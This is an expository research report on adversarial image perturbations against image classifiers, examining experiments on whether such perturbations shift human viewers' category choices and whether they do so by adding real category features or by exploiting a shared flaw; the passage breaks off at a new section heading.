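# Do adversarial images sway people by adding real category features or by exploiting a flaw shared with machines?

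## Adversarial images, human viewers and the three meanings of "noise"

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make an image classifier give a wrong answer or a specific answer chosen by the attacker. These classifiers are neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights using labelled photographs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named the altered images "adversarial examples". People were surprised at the time that a change hardly anyone would notice could make a network give almost any answer.

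Researchers at first assumed that adversarial images did not affect people. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow reasoned that if brains made the same mistakes as networks, images built to fool networks would be optical illusions for us, and he thought they plainly were not. He later co-wrote two papers reporting that such images do push people's choices slightly towards the category the attack on the networks targeted. Researchers dispute whether this happens because the perturbation adds faint signs of that category or because it exploits a weakness that human and machine vision share. Much of the argument depends on how researchers compute these images.

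### The panda and the gibbon

A digital photograph is a list of numbers, with three for each pixel that give its red, green and blue values from 0 to 255. A classifier takes in this list and returns a probability for each category it was trained on.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard example of an adversarial image. GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, classified a photograph as a panda with 60% confidence. After the researchers added a faint pattern, it classified the picture as a gibbon with 99% confidence. A person sees the same panda both times. The change is smaller than one step on the 0 to 255 scale of pixel values, so an ordinary image file cannot store it, as *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) points out. Even when the pattern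 is magnified until it is visible, people recognise no structure in it.

The pattern comes from the network's gradient, which gives, for every number in the image, the direction in which a tiny shift would raise or lower the network's error. Goodfellow and colleagues shifted every number by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that raises the error:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, J the network's error and δ the perturbation. The formula only pushes the network's answer away from "panda", so nobody chose the new answer, "gibbon", in advance.

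Shifts that small can matter because their effects add up. If a classifier multiplies each of the n numbers in the image by a weight and sums the results, and every shift has size ε and the same sign as its weight, the total changes by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of the weights. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers, so even tiny shifts can change the total a lot. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out. Their typical total grows only with the square root of n, which makes it roughly 440 times smaller for such an image. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave enough like one for the same reasoning to apply. This arithmetic doesn't show whether the weights correspond to real features of pandas or gibbons, and the later disagreement starts with that question.

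### Aiming at a category

The experiments on people mostly use targeted attacks, in which the researcher picks the wrong answer in advance. That answer is the target category. The attack is then a small optimisation problem:

minimise −log P(target | x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

P(target | x + δ) is the probability that the network assigns to the target category when it is given the perturbed image. The negative logarithm turns a low probability into a large penalty. The penalty is about 4.6 when the probability is 1% and about 0.01 when it is 99%. The constraint prevents any number in the image from changing by more than ε.

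Elsayed and colleagues solve the problem by repeating three operations. They compute the gradient, move every number by up to two levels in the direction that makes the target more likely, and bring any number that is now more than ε from its original value back within that limit. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes the basic move as a "little push" from airplane towards cat.

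Three common values of ε are 2, 16 and 32. At ε = 2, a mid-grey pixel with the value 128 in each colour can end anywhere from 126 to 130, a shift of less than 1% of the scale. At ε = 16 the range is 112 to 144, and at ε = 32 it is 96 to 160, an eighth of the scale in either direction. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) describes a pair of pictures at ε = 2 as virtually identical to a participant and a pair at ε = 16 as more obviously manipulated. Elsayed and colleagues chose 32 for their main comparison because viewers could notice the change on a screen but, given time to look, would still name the original object.

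The symbol ‖δ‖∞ (the ℓ∞ norm) stands for the largest change to any single number. The main alternative, the ℓ2 norm, combines all the changes:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|  and  ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²)

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 measures can rank the same pair of perturbations in opposite orders. Changing every number in a 256 by 256 color image by 2 levels gives an ℓ∞ size of 2 and an ℓ2 size of about 887. Changing a single number by 255 gives 255 on both measures. Szegedy and colleagues used ℓ2 and looked for the smallest change that would produce the target answer. Researchers running the human experiments instead set an ℓ∞ limit and optimize the perturbation as far as they can within it, so their perturbations are usually stronger than the minimum needed to fool a network.

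Neither number measures how visible a change is. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, concede that no distance measure perfectly matches human judgements of similarity. For example, a limit of ε = 2 allows both a scatter of unrelated specks and the outline of an ear. In this report, ε means the ℓ∞ limit on the 0 to 255 scale unless another measure is stated.

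### Reaching a viewer whose weights nobody has

Computing an adversarial perturbation this way requires the network's weights, because the gradient depends on them. Nobody has the equivalent values for a human brain, so nobody can compute how to change a pixel to make a particular person see a cat. Researchers instead rely on transfer, the effect of a perturbation on a network or person that wasn't used to compute it. Szegedy and colleagues found transfer between networks with different designs, and even between networks trained on separate sets of images.

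Perturbations don't transfer reliably, though. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of them transfer, depending on the networks and the images. Making another network give a chosen wrong answer is harder than making it err in any way. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they computed a targeted perturbation on one network, another network gave the target answer at most 4% of the time.

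Their remedy was an ensemble, a group of networks that the perturbation must fool all at once. A pattern that works only through the quirks of one network does little to the others, so the optimisation favours patterns to which the whole group responds. With four networks in the ensemble, the fifth gave the target answer for between 11% and 46% of the images. (These perturbations were also somewhat larger, but Liu and colleagues report that enlarging the single-network ones had not helped.)

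A human viewer then takes the place of the fifth network. Elsayed and colleagues used ten networks and averaged the logarithms of their probabilities:

P_ens(y | x) ∝ exp( (1/10) Σₖ log Pₖ(y | x) )

They ran the same targeted attack with P_ens in place of P. This is a sensible way to search for images that might affect people, but it gives little evidence of why they would. Ten networks may all respond to a pattern because it resembles cat fur, or because they share a defect from learning from the same photographs by similar methods.

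The kind of network used to compute a perturbation also matters. A standard network is trained only on ordinary images, while a robust network is also trained on perturbed images with their correct labels, so that small perturbations are less likely to change its answers. In Goodfellow and colleagues' version of this training, clean images and freshly perturbed ones each contributed half the training error. According to *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), such training also makes the perturbations computed on a network easier for people to understand. Evidence about perturbations from robust networks may therefore not apply to the speckle that standard networks produce.

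Studies of human viewers usually use a forced choice, a task in which the person must pick one of the offered answers. Elsayed and Mozer give the example of two altered copies of a photograph of a vase, with the question "Which image is more cat-like?" Neither looks like a cat, but the person cannot answer "neither". If the perturbations make no difference, the choices should split evenly, so even a weak influence will show up over enough trials. However, a choice of "more cat-like" does not establish that the person saw anything like a cat.

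### What "just noise" can mean

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) write that casual observers take these perturbations for "irrelevant noise", if they notice them at all. The phrase combines three claims that need separate evidence.

A change may be noise because viewers can't detect it. When they compare the altered image with the original, they do no better than chance at telling which is which. In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made a network misclassify photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

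A change may instead be noise because it is unnameable. The viewer may see it clearly but cannot say what it depicts or which category it favours, even when it is magnified.

Or the change may be uninformative about the category. A pattern is uninformative about cats if it appears no more often in photographs of cats than in photographs of other things, so that finding it doesn't make a cat more likely. The photographs compared have to be natural ones, because every targeted perturbation carries information about its target in the trivial sense that it was computed from that target, and a secret code would do the same. The open question is whether the pattern also goes with the category in unaltered photographs.

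Two cases from the early papers show how much these meanings differ. Szegedy and colleagues covered handwritten digits with random noise until they were hardly readable. That noise is easy to see and has nothing to do with any digit. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a very simple classifier, a weighted sum of pixels, to tell 3s from 7s. It erred on 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of perturbed ones. The perturbation changed each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, which is easy to see, but people could not readily recognise its relation to 3s and 7s. It still carried information about the digits, because the weighted sum it shifted separates real 3s from real 7s very well.

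| Change to the image | Can a viewer detect it? | Can a viewer name its content? | Does it carry information about a category? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy random noise over a digit (Szegedy and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
| The pattern for 3s and 7s (Goodfellow and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes, through the weighted sum that it shifts |
| Cat-fur texture at 2 levels of brightness (an imagined case) | Barely, if at all | Yes, once magnified | Yes |
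| The panda perturbation (Goodfellow and colleagues) | No | No, even when magnified | Disputed |

If a perturbation shifts people's choices, their visual systems have registered it, whether or not they could report noticing anything. That counts against calling it "undetectable", in at least a weak sense. The shift alone doesn't show whether the pattern has nameable content or whether it is informative, and the proposed explanations differ on both points.

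One view is that the perturbation adds faint but real features of the target category, such as fur texture, edges or object parts, which people would recognise if they were stronger. Another is that it carries non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the category in natural images but that a small perturbation can reverse. On this view, people use these patterns as networks do but cannot name them. A third view is that the perturbation exploits a flaw shared by people and networks, in that both respond to image changes that are not evidence for the category they report.

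Elsayed and colleagues used language that fits more than one of these views in the same paper, referring to both "true feature information" and "illusions" shared by networks and the brain. The views can also be compatible, since one perturbation can contain a faint ear, an unnamed texture statistic, and a good deal that means nothing.

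## What the experiments on people found, and what image damage can explain

Most of the evidence that these perturbations affect people comes from two papers, by Elsayed and colleagues (2018) and Veerabadran and colleagues (2023). Both teams had to address a serious alternative explanation, that adding a pattern to a photograph damages it. People who glimpse a damaged photograph of a cat will make more mistakes. If they can answer only "cat" or "dog", every mistake looks like a success for an attack aimed at "dog".

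### The 2018 experiment

Elsayed and colleagues tested 38 people recruited from their own institute. Participants sat 61 cm from a screen in a dim room and looked at a cross. A photograph about 15 cm wide then appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns of 20 milliseconds each. Psychologists use such patterns, called masks, to cut short the brain's processing of a picture that has just disappeared. Participants pressed one of two buttons to identify the picture. Each session used one pair of categories: cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. Each participant completed 140 to 950 trials.

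The researchers showed the pictures briefly for two reasons. First, people who get a proper look at a cat almost never call it a dog, so a slight push towards "dog" would not show in their answers. After a glimpse, they make some errors even on clean pictures, so a small effect can show up as a change in the error rate. Second, the researchers wanted human vision to work more like the networks, which pass information one way, from the pixels to the answer. The brain also has many feedback connections, and a short masked display gives them little time to act.

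Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) also changed their networks to resemble the eye. Human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, so a perturbation made of fine detail in the corners of a picture would be invisible to someone looking at the middle. They therefore put a layer in front of each of their ten networks that blurred the image more towards the edges, and calculated the amount of blur from measurements of macaque vision and the viewer's distance to the screen. In the preprint *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, they suspected that this layer was important, mainly because a few example pictures looked less dog-like without it. Veerabadran and colleagues later tested this and did not detect a reliable gain from the blurring.

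The pictures came in four conditions:

- **Clean.** The photograph had no perturbation. The researchers only compressed its brightness range slightly, as they did for the altered versions.
- **Adversarial.** They perturbed a cat towards "dog", or a dog towards "cat", with ε = 32. They kept only pictures that fooled all ten networks.
- **Flipped control.** They turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph.
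- **"False".** The photograph showed something else, such as an airplane, and they perturbed it towards one of the two categories with ε = 40. The participant still had to answer "cat" or "dog", so neither answer could be right.

Flipping a perturbation preserves its strength and its mix of coarse and fine detail, but a stroke that ran along the cat's ear now lands near its feet. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested the effect on two networks they had not used to compute the perturbations. Their slides, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Human*, give the results for one of them on cats and dogs. It was right on 99% of clean pictures, 93% of those with flipped perturbations and 8.7% of adversarial ones. The flipped perturbations therefore did some harm, but they made the network give the target answer only 1.3% of the time.

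People made more mistakes on adversarial pictures than on clean or flipped ones. The table gives the 2018 results for each pair of categories, with the two unseen networks for comparison.

| Pair | People tested | Less accurate on adversarial than on clean pictures | Less accurate on adversarial than on flipped pictures | Adversarial against flipped, averaged over trials | Unseen networks giving the target answer |
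|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 35 | 29 | 22 | p < 0.001 | 87% and 89% |
| Spider and snake | 24 | 19 | 16 | p = 0.05 | 85% and 87% |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 | p < 0.001 | 57% and 74% |

The comparison with flipped pictures matters more than the one with clean pictures, but its result is less lopsided. If the perturbation's fit to the picture made no difference, about half the people in each group would do worse on the adversarial version by chance. That would be 17 or 18 of the 35 people who saw cats and dogs, but 22 did worse. The averages over all trials are stronger evidence than these counts because they reflect how much worse each person did.

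In the "false" condition, people chose the target category more than half the time for all three pairs. The bias was largest for spiders and snakes, then cats and dogs, then broccoli and cabbage. In the comparison with flipped pictures, however, spiders and snakes gave the weakest statistical result, possibly only because that group was the smallest.

People answered faster for the pairs where the perturbation influenced them more, and Elsayed and colleagues interpret the speed as confidence. The correlation across pairs was perfect, but it is based on only three points. The preprint also reports that the bias was significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly. This could reflect confidence, as the researchers suggest, or the rest of the picture could have gradually outweighed a weak early signal.

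### One data set in two papers

Experiment 1 in the 2023 paper also had 38 participants, with 35 of them tested on cats and dogs, 24 on spiders and snakes, and 32 on broccoli and cabbage. Veerabadran and colleagues write in their data statement that this experiment was "originally presented" in the 2018 paper, so the two reports count as one experiment rather than an original and a replication.

The later paper adds that error rates were 4 to 9 percentage points higher for adversarial pictures than for flipped ones (95% confidence interval). That interval may be slightly too narrow, because the degrees of freedom suggest that the test treated the 91 combinations of person and category pair as separate observations, although many people took part in more than one pair. The main text of the 2023 paper leaves out the "false" condition, even though it bears on one of the objections that Veerabadran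 and colleagues raise against Experiment 1. They point out that people may have noticed only that an adversarial picture was a poor example of its true category, without seeing any sign of the target category.

### How far damage explains the 2018 results

Damage could raise the error rate by making the whole picture harder to see. The flipped control largely rules this out, because a perturbation of the same strength and texture caused fewer errors when it was upside down.

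The perturbation could also cause errors by hiding the parts of the picture that people need. The researchers computed each perturbation for one particular photograph, so it can fall exactly on the edge of a cat's ear or on its whiskers. When it is flipped upside down, it falls on something less useful. A viewer who can't make out the ear may guess, and half of the guesses will be "dog". If the adversarial version made people unable to make out the animal at all on an extra 12% of trials, and they guessed evenly, their error rate would rise by 6 points. That is near the middle of the 4 to 9 point rise that Experiment 1 found. This could happen without anything dog-like in the picture, and the flipped control can't rule it out.

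Veerabadran and colleagues tested this possibility by giving 50 people, recruited online, a version of the cat and dog task with no time limit. The error rate was 0.135 for adversarial pictures and 0.089 for controls, so people made about 50% more mistakes on the adversarial pictures even with unlimited viewing. If the perturbation were only a faint misleading hint, the plainly visible cat should outweigh it given enough time. Errors would be expected to persist if the perturbation had removed some of the evidence for "cat". The researchers accept that such hiding may explain part of the effect in Experiment 1, but the result doesn't prove it, because a strong enough dog-like cue could also keep misleading people.

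The difference of 4.6 points also fits poorly with how Elsayed and colleagues summarized their 2018 results. In their slides, they conclude that the effect "mostly vanishes" with long viewing. Their example is one picture of a spider. Four of six people called it a snake after a glimpse, but none of 13 did in a later survey without time pressure. The online test is better evidence, at least for cats and dogs at ε = 32, because it didn't rely on one striking picture.

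Damage explains the results in the "false" condition much less well. A picture of an airplane contains no cat or dog for the perturbation to hide. The researchers pushed equal numbers of pictures towards each category, so a viewer who saw only a damaged airplane would match the target half the time, even if they preferred one button. People matched it more often than that. Elsayed and colleagues wrote in the preprint that this result "partially" addressed the worry about damage, and changed the word to "largely" in the published version.

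The stronger word seems fair for the "false" pictures, where the result shows that a perturbation can steer a choice when neither answer is right and ε is 40. In the adversarial condition, where a real cat is in the picture and ε is 32, the same kind of steering may cause most of the extra errors, or only a few of them, with hiding responsible for the rest. The experiment can't show how many errors each one caused.

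### Pairs of pictures and no time limit

In the remaining experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used a different task. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a named category. Both versions showed the same object, such as a vase or an omelette, so seeing it clearly gave no reason to prefer either. The pictures stayed on the screen until the participant answered.

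The researchers used an ensemble of six networks and much smaller perturbations, with ε at 2, 4, 8 and 16. People took part online, on screens of different sizes and at different distances. To help the perturbations work across these conditions, the researchers repeatedly rotated, shrank and shifted each image at random while computing its perturbation. Each participant answered 96 scored questions and eight "catch" questions with obvious answers, such as whether an ordinary dog or an ordinary cat was more cat-like. The researchers excluded anyone who got too many catch questions wrong.

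The three experiments differed in what the two versions were. The last column of the table pools the four perturbation sizes.

| Experiment | The two versions of the photograph | Question | People | Choices of the predicted version above 50% (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat made more cat-like for the networks, and the same cat made less cat-like | Which looks more cat-like? | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
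| 3 | Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored left to right | Which looks more cat-like? | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object perturbed towards "truck" | Which looks more cat-like? In other blocks: which looks more truck-like? | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

Experiments 2 and 3 used dogs, birds and bottles as well as cats, and Experiment 4 used three other pairs of targets. People favoured the predicted version in all these conditions, though the bias was stronger for some categories than others. The bias grew with ε but was already reliable at ε = 2.

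According to Elsayed and Mozer, participants typically said that their choices seemed arbitrary. The researchers had told them that their answers would be compared with those of a machine doing the same task, which may have encouraged some people to look for odd details. But those people would still have had to find the cues a machine might use.

Veerabadran and colleagues also checked whether a few unusual pictures produced the result in Experiment 4. The bias of individual pictures followed a roughly normal distribution in almost all conditions, with no sign of a small group of outliers. The effects disappeared when the researchers shuffled the data. In a separate task, people named single perturbed pictures with relatively few errors even at ε = 16, so the perturbations had not changed the pictures' apparent category or made them unrecognisable.

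### A small effect beside the networks

At ε = 2 in Experiment 4, people chose the version that matched the question on 52% of trials. Given the same kind of choice, a network that the researchers had not used to compute the perturbations did so on 85.3% of trials. Guessing would give 50%, so the effect on the network was almost 18 times as large as the effect on people. Over all 96 scored questions, a person who scored 52% would give only about two more matching answers than expected from guessing.

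Inattention must explain some of the gap, because people who aren't looking will guess, but it can't explain much. If people behaved like the network whenever they paid attention and guessed the rest of the time, they would have to guess on about 94% of trials to end up at 52%. People guessing that often would have struggled with the catch questions. Veerabadran and colleagues also treat inattention as a minor factor and attribute most of the gap to real differences between people and networks, such as the brain's feedback connections and its much richer visual experience.

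How strongly a picture affected people was only weakly related to how strongly it affected networks. Across pictures, the rank correlation between the human bias and that of an unseen network was 0.13 in Experiment 2, 0.29 in Experiment 3 and 0.18 in Experiment 4. (A value of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 unrelated ones.) The positive correlations support a common influence, but they are low enough that a network's response is a poor guide to how a given picture will affect people.

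### The same pictures with a different question

Image damage remains a good explanation for Experiment 2. Making a cat "more cat-like" for a network may sharpen it, and making it "less cat-like" may blur it. A person who picks the sharper cat is answering the question sensibly, as Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge.

A sharper view of the true object cannot explain the choices in Experiment 3, because neither version shows a cat. The researchers also used a stricter control than in 2018. The left and right halves of a photograph tend to resemble each other more than the top and bottom do, so a perturbation mirrored left to right falls on more similar parts of the image than one flipped top to bottom. But two perturbations with the same statistics need not be equally visible when added to a picture. When the researchers tested this, the version perturbed towards the target did look more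 distorted than the mirrored one. People might have picked it because it looked strange rather than because it looked like a cat. Veerabadran and colleagues report a further analysis in which perceived distortion did not drive the choices, and the experiment is evidence against the image-damage explanation only when combined with that analysis.

Experiment 4 doesn't need it. Take an omelette with one version perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Suppose that people lean towards the cat version by an amount q because it looks clearer, or stranger, or better in some other way. Suppose too that they lean by an amount s towards whichever version fits the question. Then:

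P(cat version | "Which is more cat-like?") = 0.5 + q + s

P(truck version | "Which is more truck-like?") = 0.5 − q + s

The average of the two is 0.5 + s, which does not depend on q. A strong preference for the clearer picture might raise the matching answers to 60% on the cat question, but it would lower them to 40% on the truck question, leaving the average at 50%. People's actual average was above 50%, so they must have been responding to some difference between the pictures that was relevant to the question.

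This is the strongest reply to the damage explanation in either paper. It uses small perturbations and unlimited viewing, and it doesn't depend on a control perturbation being equally visible. Its weakness, which the researchers mention, is that the question barely makes sense. People may have interpreted "more cat-like" in different ways when looking at two omelettes. Those differences would probably add noise and make the effect harder to find.

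The choice of categories is a more important limit. All four pairs of targets set an animal against a manufactured object: sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, and elephant and clock. If perturbations towards animals tended to look a little rougher or more curved than those towards objects, people could do better than chance without detecting anything specific to cats or sheep. Their preference for one picture would then change with the question, so it would not cancel out as q does. The "false" condition from 2018 partly addresses this, because people had to choose between cat and dog or between spider and snake. But those perturbations were far larger, and the pictures appeared only briefly.

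### Later work and reanalyses

All seven people who wrote the 2018 paper also co-wrote the 2023 one, so independent tests would be especially valuable. The participants' responses from 2023 are public, so others can reanalyze them. *Author Correction* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2024) amended only picture credits and missing references and did not change the results.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) give some reason for caution in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, although they examined other data. They reanalysed a study by Zhou and Firestone of more obviously artificial images, such as synthetic shapes and textures, and ran five experiments of their own. Agreement between people and networks was much weaker than the original study had suggested, and it depended on which images the experimenters picked. For some well-known ways of making such images,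 they found no agreement. Elsayed and colleagues selected their pictures by whether they fooled networks, not by how people answered, so they are less likely to have picked out a human effect by accident. This doesn't show whether the effect would appear with other attacks or categories.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) comes closer to addressing viewing time. It reports that images from common attacks do fool people, in contrast to the 2018 finding that people with enough time generally get the answer right. It suggests this may be because the perturbations act on the same ranges of coarse and fine detail that people use to classify images. The study does not directly replicate either paper. A higher error rate is also consistent with image damage, since disturbing the detail that people rely on damages the picture. Evidence against damage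 would require people's wrong answers to lean towards the target category.

### Several causes would give the same results

The "false" condition and Experiment 4 give good evidence that a perturbation towards a category makes people slightly more likely to choose it. Image damage alone doesn't explain that. But the researchers selected perturbations by their effect on networks, not by what they contained, so real category features, non-robust features and a shared flaw could each produce the result in Experiment 4.

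The perturbation might even work by weakening features already in the image. If part of an omelette looks very slightly like a truck's wheel, weakening that part would make the picture less truck-like. People would then choose it more often as the "cat" picture, even though no cat features had been added.

The mirrored control in Experiment 3 narrows the possibilities a little. A patch of fur is still fur when mirrored, so if texture worked equally well anywhere in the picture, people should have had little reason to prefer the unmirrored version. They did prefer it, so at least part of the effect depends on where the perturbation falls. This could be because the perturbation adds a recognizable part, such as an ear, that has to be in the right place, or because it adds an unnameable pattern that has to line up with the object's edges.

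Elsayed and colleagues noticed changes to edges and textures in their pictures, but they say they ran no controlled experiment on how the perturbations work. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the shared response to subtle statistics of natural images. Testing either idea would require changing a perturbation's content while keeping its target the same, but Experiments 1 to 4 varied only the target, size and orientation.

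## The view that perturbations add real category features

The simplest explanation for the human results is that a perturbation towards "cat" makes a picture look slightly more like a cat. On this view, people who lean towards "cat" are responding to weak evidence much as they respond to strong evidence, and the results don't require a special weakness in their vision.

### Why transfer suggests real features

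If one pattern pushes several networks towards "dog", it may reflect something they have all learned about dogs. Elsayed and colleagues treated transfer between networks as a clue that perturbations might affect people too. They added that attacks built to work under many conditions sometimes produce images that look meaningful, which would make sense if the images carried true information about the target category.

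They took two examples from other researchers. In the first, an attack altered a photograph of a cat so that a network labelled it a computer, even after geometric changes. The altered cat has features that look computer-like to a person. The second is a patch that makes networks label an image a toaster. Its designers optimised it to work from many viewpoints, and it looks rather like a toaster. The unreadable panda perturbation, by contrast, only had to fool one network with one picture.

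The patch is weak support for a claim about subtle perturbations, though, because it is a visible, colourful sticker that can depict its target clearly. A perturbation that changes each pixel by at most 2 levels must either depict the target very faintly or work in some other way.

More recent attacks on networks fit the same pattern. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) reports that attacks designed to transfer between networks often generate clear visual features of the target category. Its explanation is that each network gives a high target probability to some set of images, and an image that fools two networks must be in both sets. Images with strong visual evidence of the target are in both sets because both networks recognise them. Images that exploit a shared defect may be in both sets too, and the argument does not establish how many there are.

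*Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) gives an example in which a network's probability for "sea lion" rises as the attack adds more sea lion features. *Dual-Flow* (2025) reports that its perturbations can make a classifier give the target answer even without the photograph. Both methods try to put target content into the image, so finding it there is less surprising than it would be with an ordinary attack. Still, *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) describes earlier work that brought out primitive features from standard networks too.

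### What changed in the 2018 pictures

Elsayed and colleagues looked through their own pictures and listed what the perturbations appeared to do:

- They broke up the edges of objects, especially with medium-sized ripples at right angles to the edge.
- They strengthened edges, either by raising the contrast or by creating a boundary between two textures.
- They altered textures.
- They took advantage of dark regions, where a small change in pixel values can look larger.

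Only some of these changes could add a sign of the target category. A new texture boundary might suggest the fold of a dog's ear, and an altered texture might suggest its coat. Breaking up an edge removes a sign of the original animal, which is the hiding effect that may explain part of the 2018 error rate. Working in dark regions makes a change easier to see, whatever the change is. (A rise of 32 levels increases a pixel value of 40 by 80%, but a value of 200 by only 16%.)

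The list is informal and not based on a controlled experiment. Such an experiment would have to test the changes separately, for example by showing people the altered textures without the altered edges.

A figure in their appendix comes closer to testing the category-feature view. They perturbed one photograph of a cat towards "dog" at ε = 32, using ensembles of one to ten networks. With ten networks the cat looks noticeably like a dog, and with fewer networks it looks less like one. Even at ε = 8, the cat looks more like a dog than it did before it was perturbed. The category-feature view predicts this result.

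However, the cat in this photograph already looked somewhat like a dog. The researchers chose it to make subtle changes obvious and didn't use it in the experiment. The figure shows that an ensemble attack can strengthen an existing likeness, but not that this happened in the pictures participants saw, most of which did not fool people who had time to look.

### Averaging perturbations until a shape appears

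Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, make the most systematic case that perturbations contain features people can recognise. They reason that because people label training photographs by recognisable features, a network that learns from those labels should depend on some of the same features, and a perturbation that fools it will probably alter them. They suggest that we can't see this in an ordinary perturbation because it contains a lot of noise, and because each network has learned only some of the features, so its perturbations contain only fragments of them.

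Their remedy is to average. They took a photograph and made ten copies, adding slightly different random noise to each. They attacked every copy with each of 270 networks, which gave them 2,700 perturbations for one photograph, and then averaged these pixel by pixel:

V(x) = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢ(x + Nᵢⱼ)

Here x is the photograph, m the number of networks (270), n the number of copies (10), Nᵢⱼ the random noise, and Vᵢ the perturbation computed on network i.

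Suppose every network darkens one pixel on the outline of a shark by 1 unit, and each perturbation also changes this pixel by a random amount of about 10 units. Nobody could see the outline in a single perturbation. If the random changes were independent, averaging 2,700 perturbations would shrink them by a factor of √2,700, or about 52, to roughly 0.2 units. The shared change would remain at 1 unit and stand out. In practice the gain is smaller, because ten perturbations from the same network share some of their noise.

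An averaged perturbation for a shark photograph contained the outline of a shark, and others contained the shape of a frog or a lemon. Menn and colleagues mention a car's tyre and a cock's crest as typical recognisable parts. When they repeated the averaging without the added noise, they still found fainter shapes. They also found shapes with two attacks that search by trial and error instead of using gradients, so the shapes don't depend on one way of computing a perturbation.

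The researchers then tested whether people could recognise the content. They split 200 averaged perturbations, made from photographs in 20 categories, into four sets and asked twelve people per set to choose a category for each perturbation. After they dropped the best and worst scores in each set, the average accuracy was 80.7%, against 5% for guessing. They gave a similar task to a network that had not helped to compute the perturbations. It correctly labelled 56% of the averaged perturbations and 5.5% of those from a single network, which is about chance. The researchers didn't test people on single-network perturbations, which is the comparison that matters most for human viewers.

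Averaging also made the perturbations stronger. Menn and colleagues set every pixel change to the same size, about 5 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, so neither kind had an advantage in size. Average accuracy was about 82% on unperturbed photographs. On networks not used to compute the perturbations, accuracy fell to 63.3% with the single-network kind and 13.2% with the averaged kind. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Perturbations therefore transfer well because of what the networks have in common, and in these images that includes something people can recognise.

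Their attempt to show that accuracy falls because of the recognisable part of each perturbation is less convincing. They used hand-drawn outlines to divide each perturbation into the area covered by the object and the background. Perturbing only the object's area cut accuracy to between 32% and 37%, while perturbing only the background left it between 61% and 69%, even though the background was larger. But they counted everything inside the outline as a human-identifiable feature, so an unnameable pattern on the object counted the same as its beak or stripes. The test shows that the effective changes are mostly on the object, but not whether they are recognisable features.

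### Removing features and adding them

The 80.7% result also needs careful reading because people were marked correct for naming the category of the *original* photograph. The attacks were untargeted, like the one on the panda. Before showing the perturbations, the researchers reversed their sign, so that light became dark, and rescaled them to have the average brightness and contrast of a photograph. People who correctly saw a shark in one of these images were recognizing the category that the attack was meant to erase.

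Menn and colleagues call this the masking effect. The perturbation contains a negative of the object's own features, so adding it to the photograph lowers their contrast. This effect is good evidence that networks depend on features people can recognise. But masking damages the image, which could help explain why people in 2018 made more errors on perturbed cats but can't directly explain why people would find one omelette more cat-like than another.

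For that, the perturbation has to add something, which Menn and colleagues call the generation effect. They found it mainly in targeted attacks, and the evidence for it is much thinner. They show two examples on photographs:

- They perturbed a Siamese cat towards "tiger". Its fur turned orange, its stripes became stronger and its blue eyes turned orange.
- They perturbed a hen towards "cock". Its crest grew larger and redder, its feathers became brighter, and a green patch appeared below its head.

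These count as real category features. But Menn and colleagues enlarged the perturbations before adding them, so that the biggest change was half the brightness range, or about 128 levels. That is four times the limit of 32 in the main 2018 comparison, and between 8 and 64 times the limits in the 2023 experiments. They don't report having people judge these images.

They also deliberately chose pairs of closely related categories. There is one obvious way to turn a hen into a cock, so different networks make similar changes and the average keeps them. A car can be turned into a snake in many ways, so the networks produce different features, which tend to cancel out. This explanation is reasonable, and it would allow each single perturbation to contain snake features that the average has lost. But it means that the method reveals the least about distant categories, such as an omelette perturbed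 towards "cat" or "truck", and those pictures gave the best evidence against image damage.

Still, the perturbations in the human experiments came from ensembles of networks rather than single ones. An ensemble attack combines the gradients of its networks at every step, which has part of the same effect as averaging. The 2023 attack also shifted and rotated the images at random, somewhat as Menn and colleagues added noise. At least some of the shared, recognisable content probably came through, but it is unknown how much did with six or ten networks instead of 270.

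### One perturbation for many images

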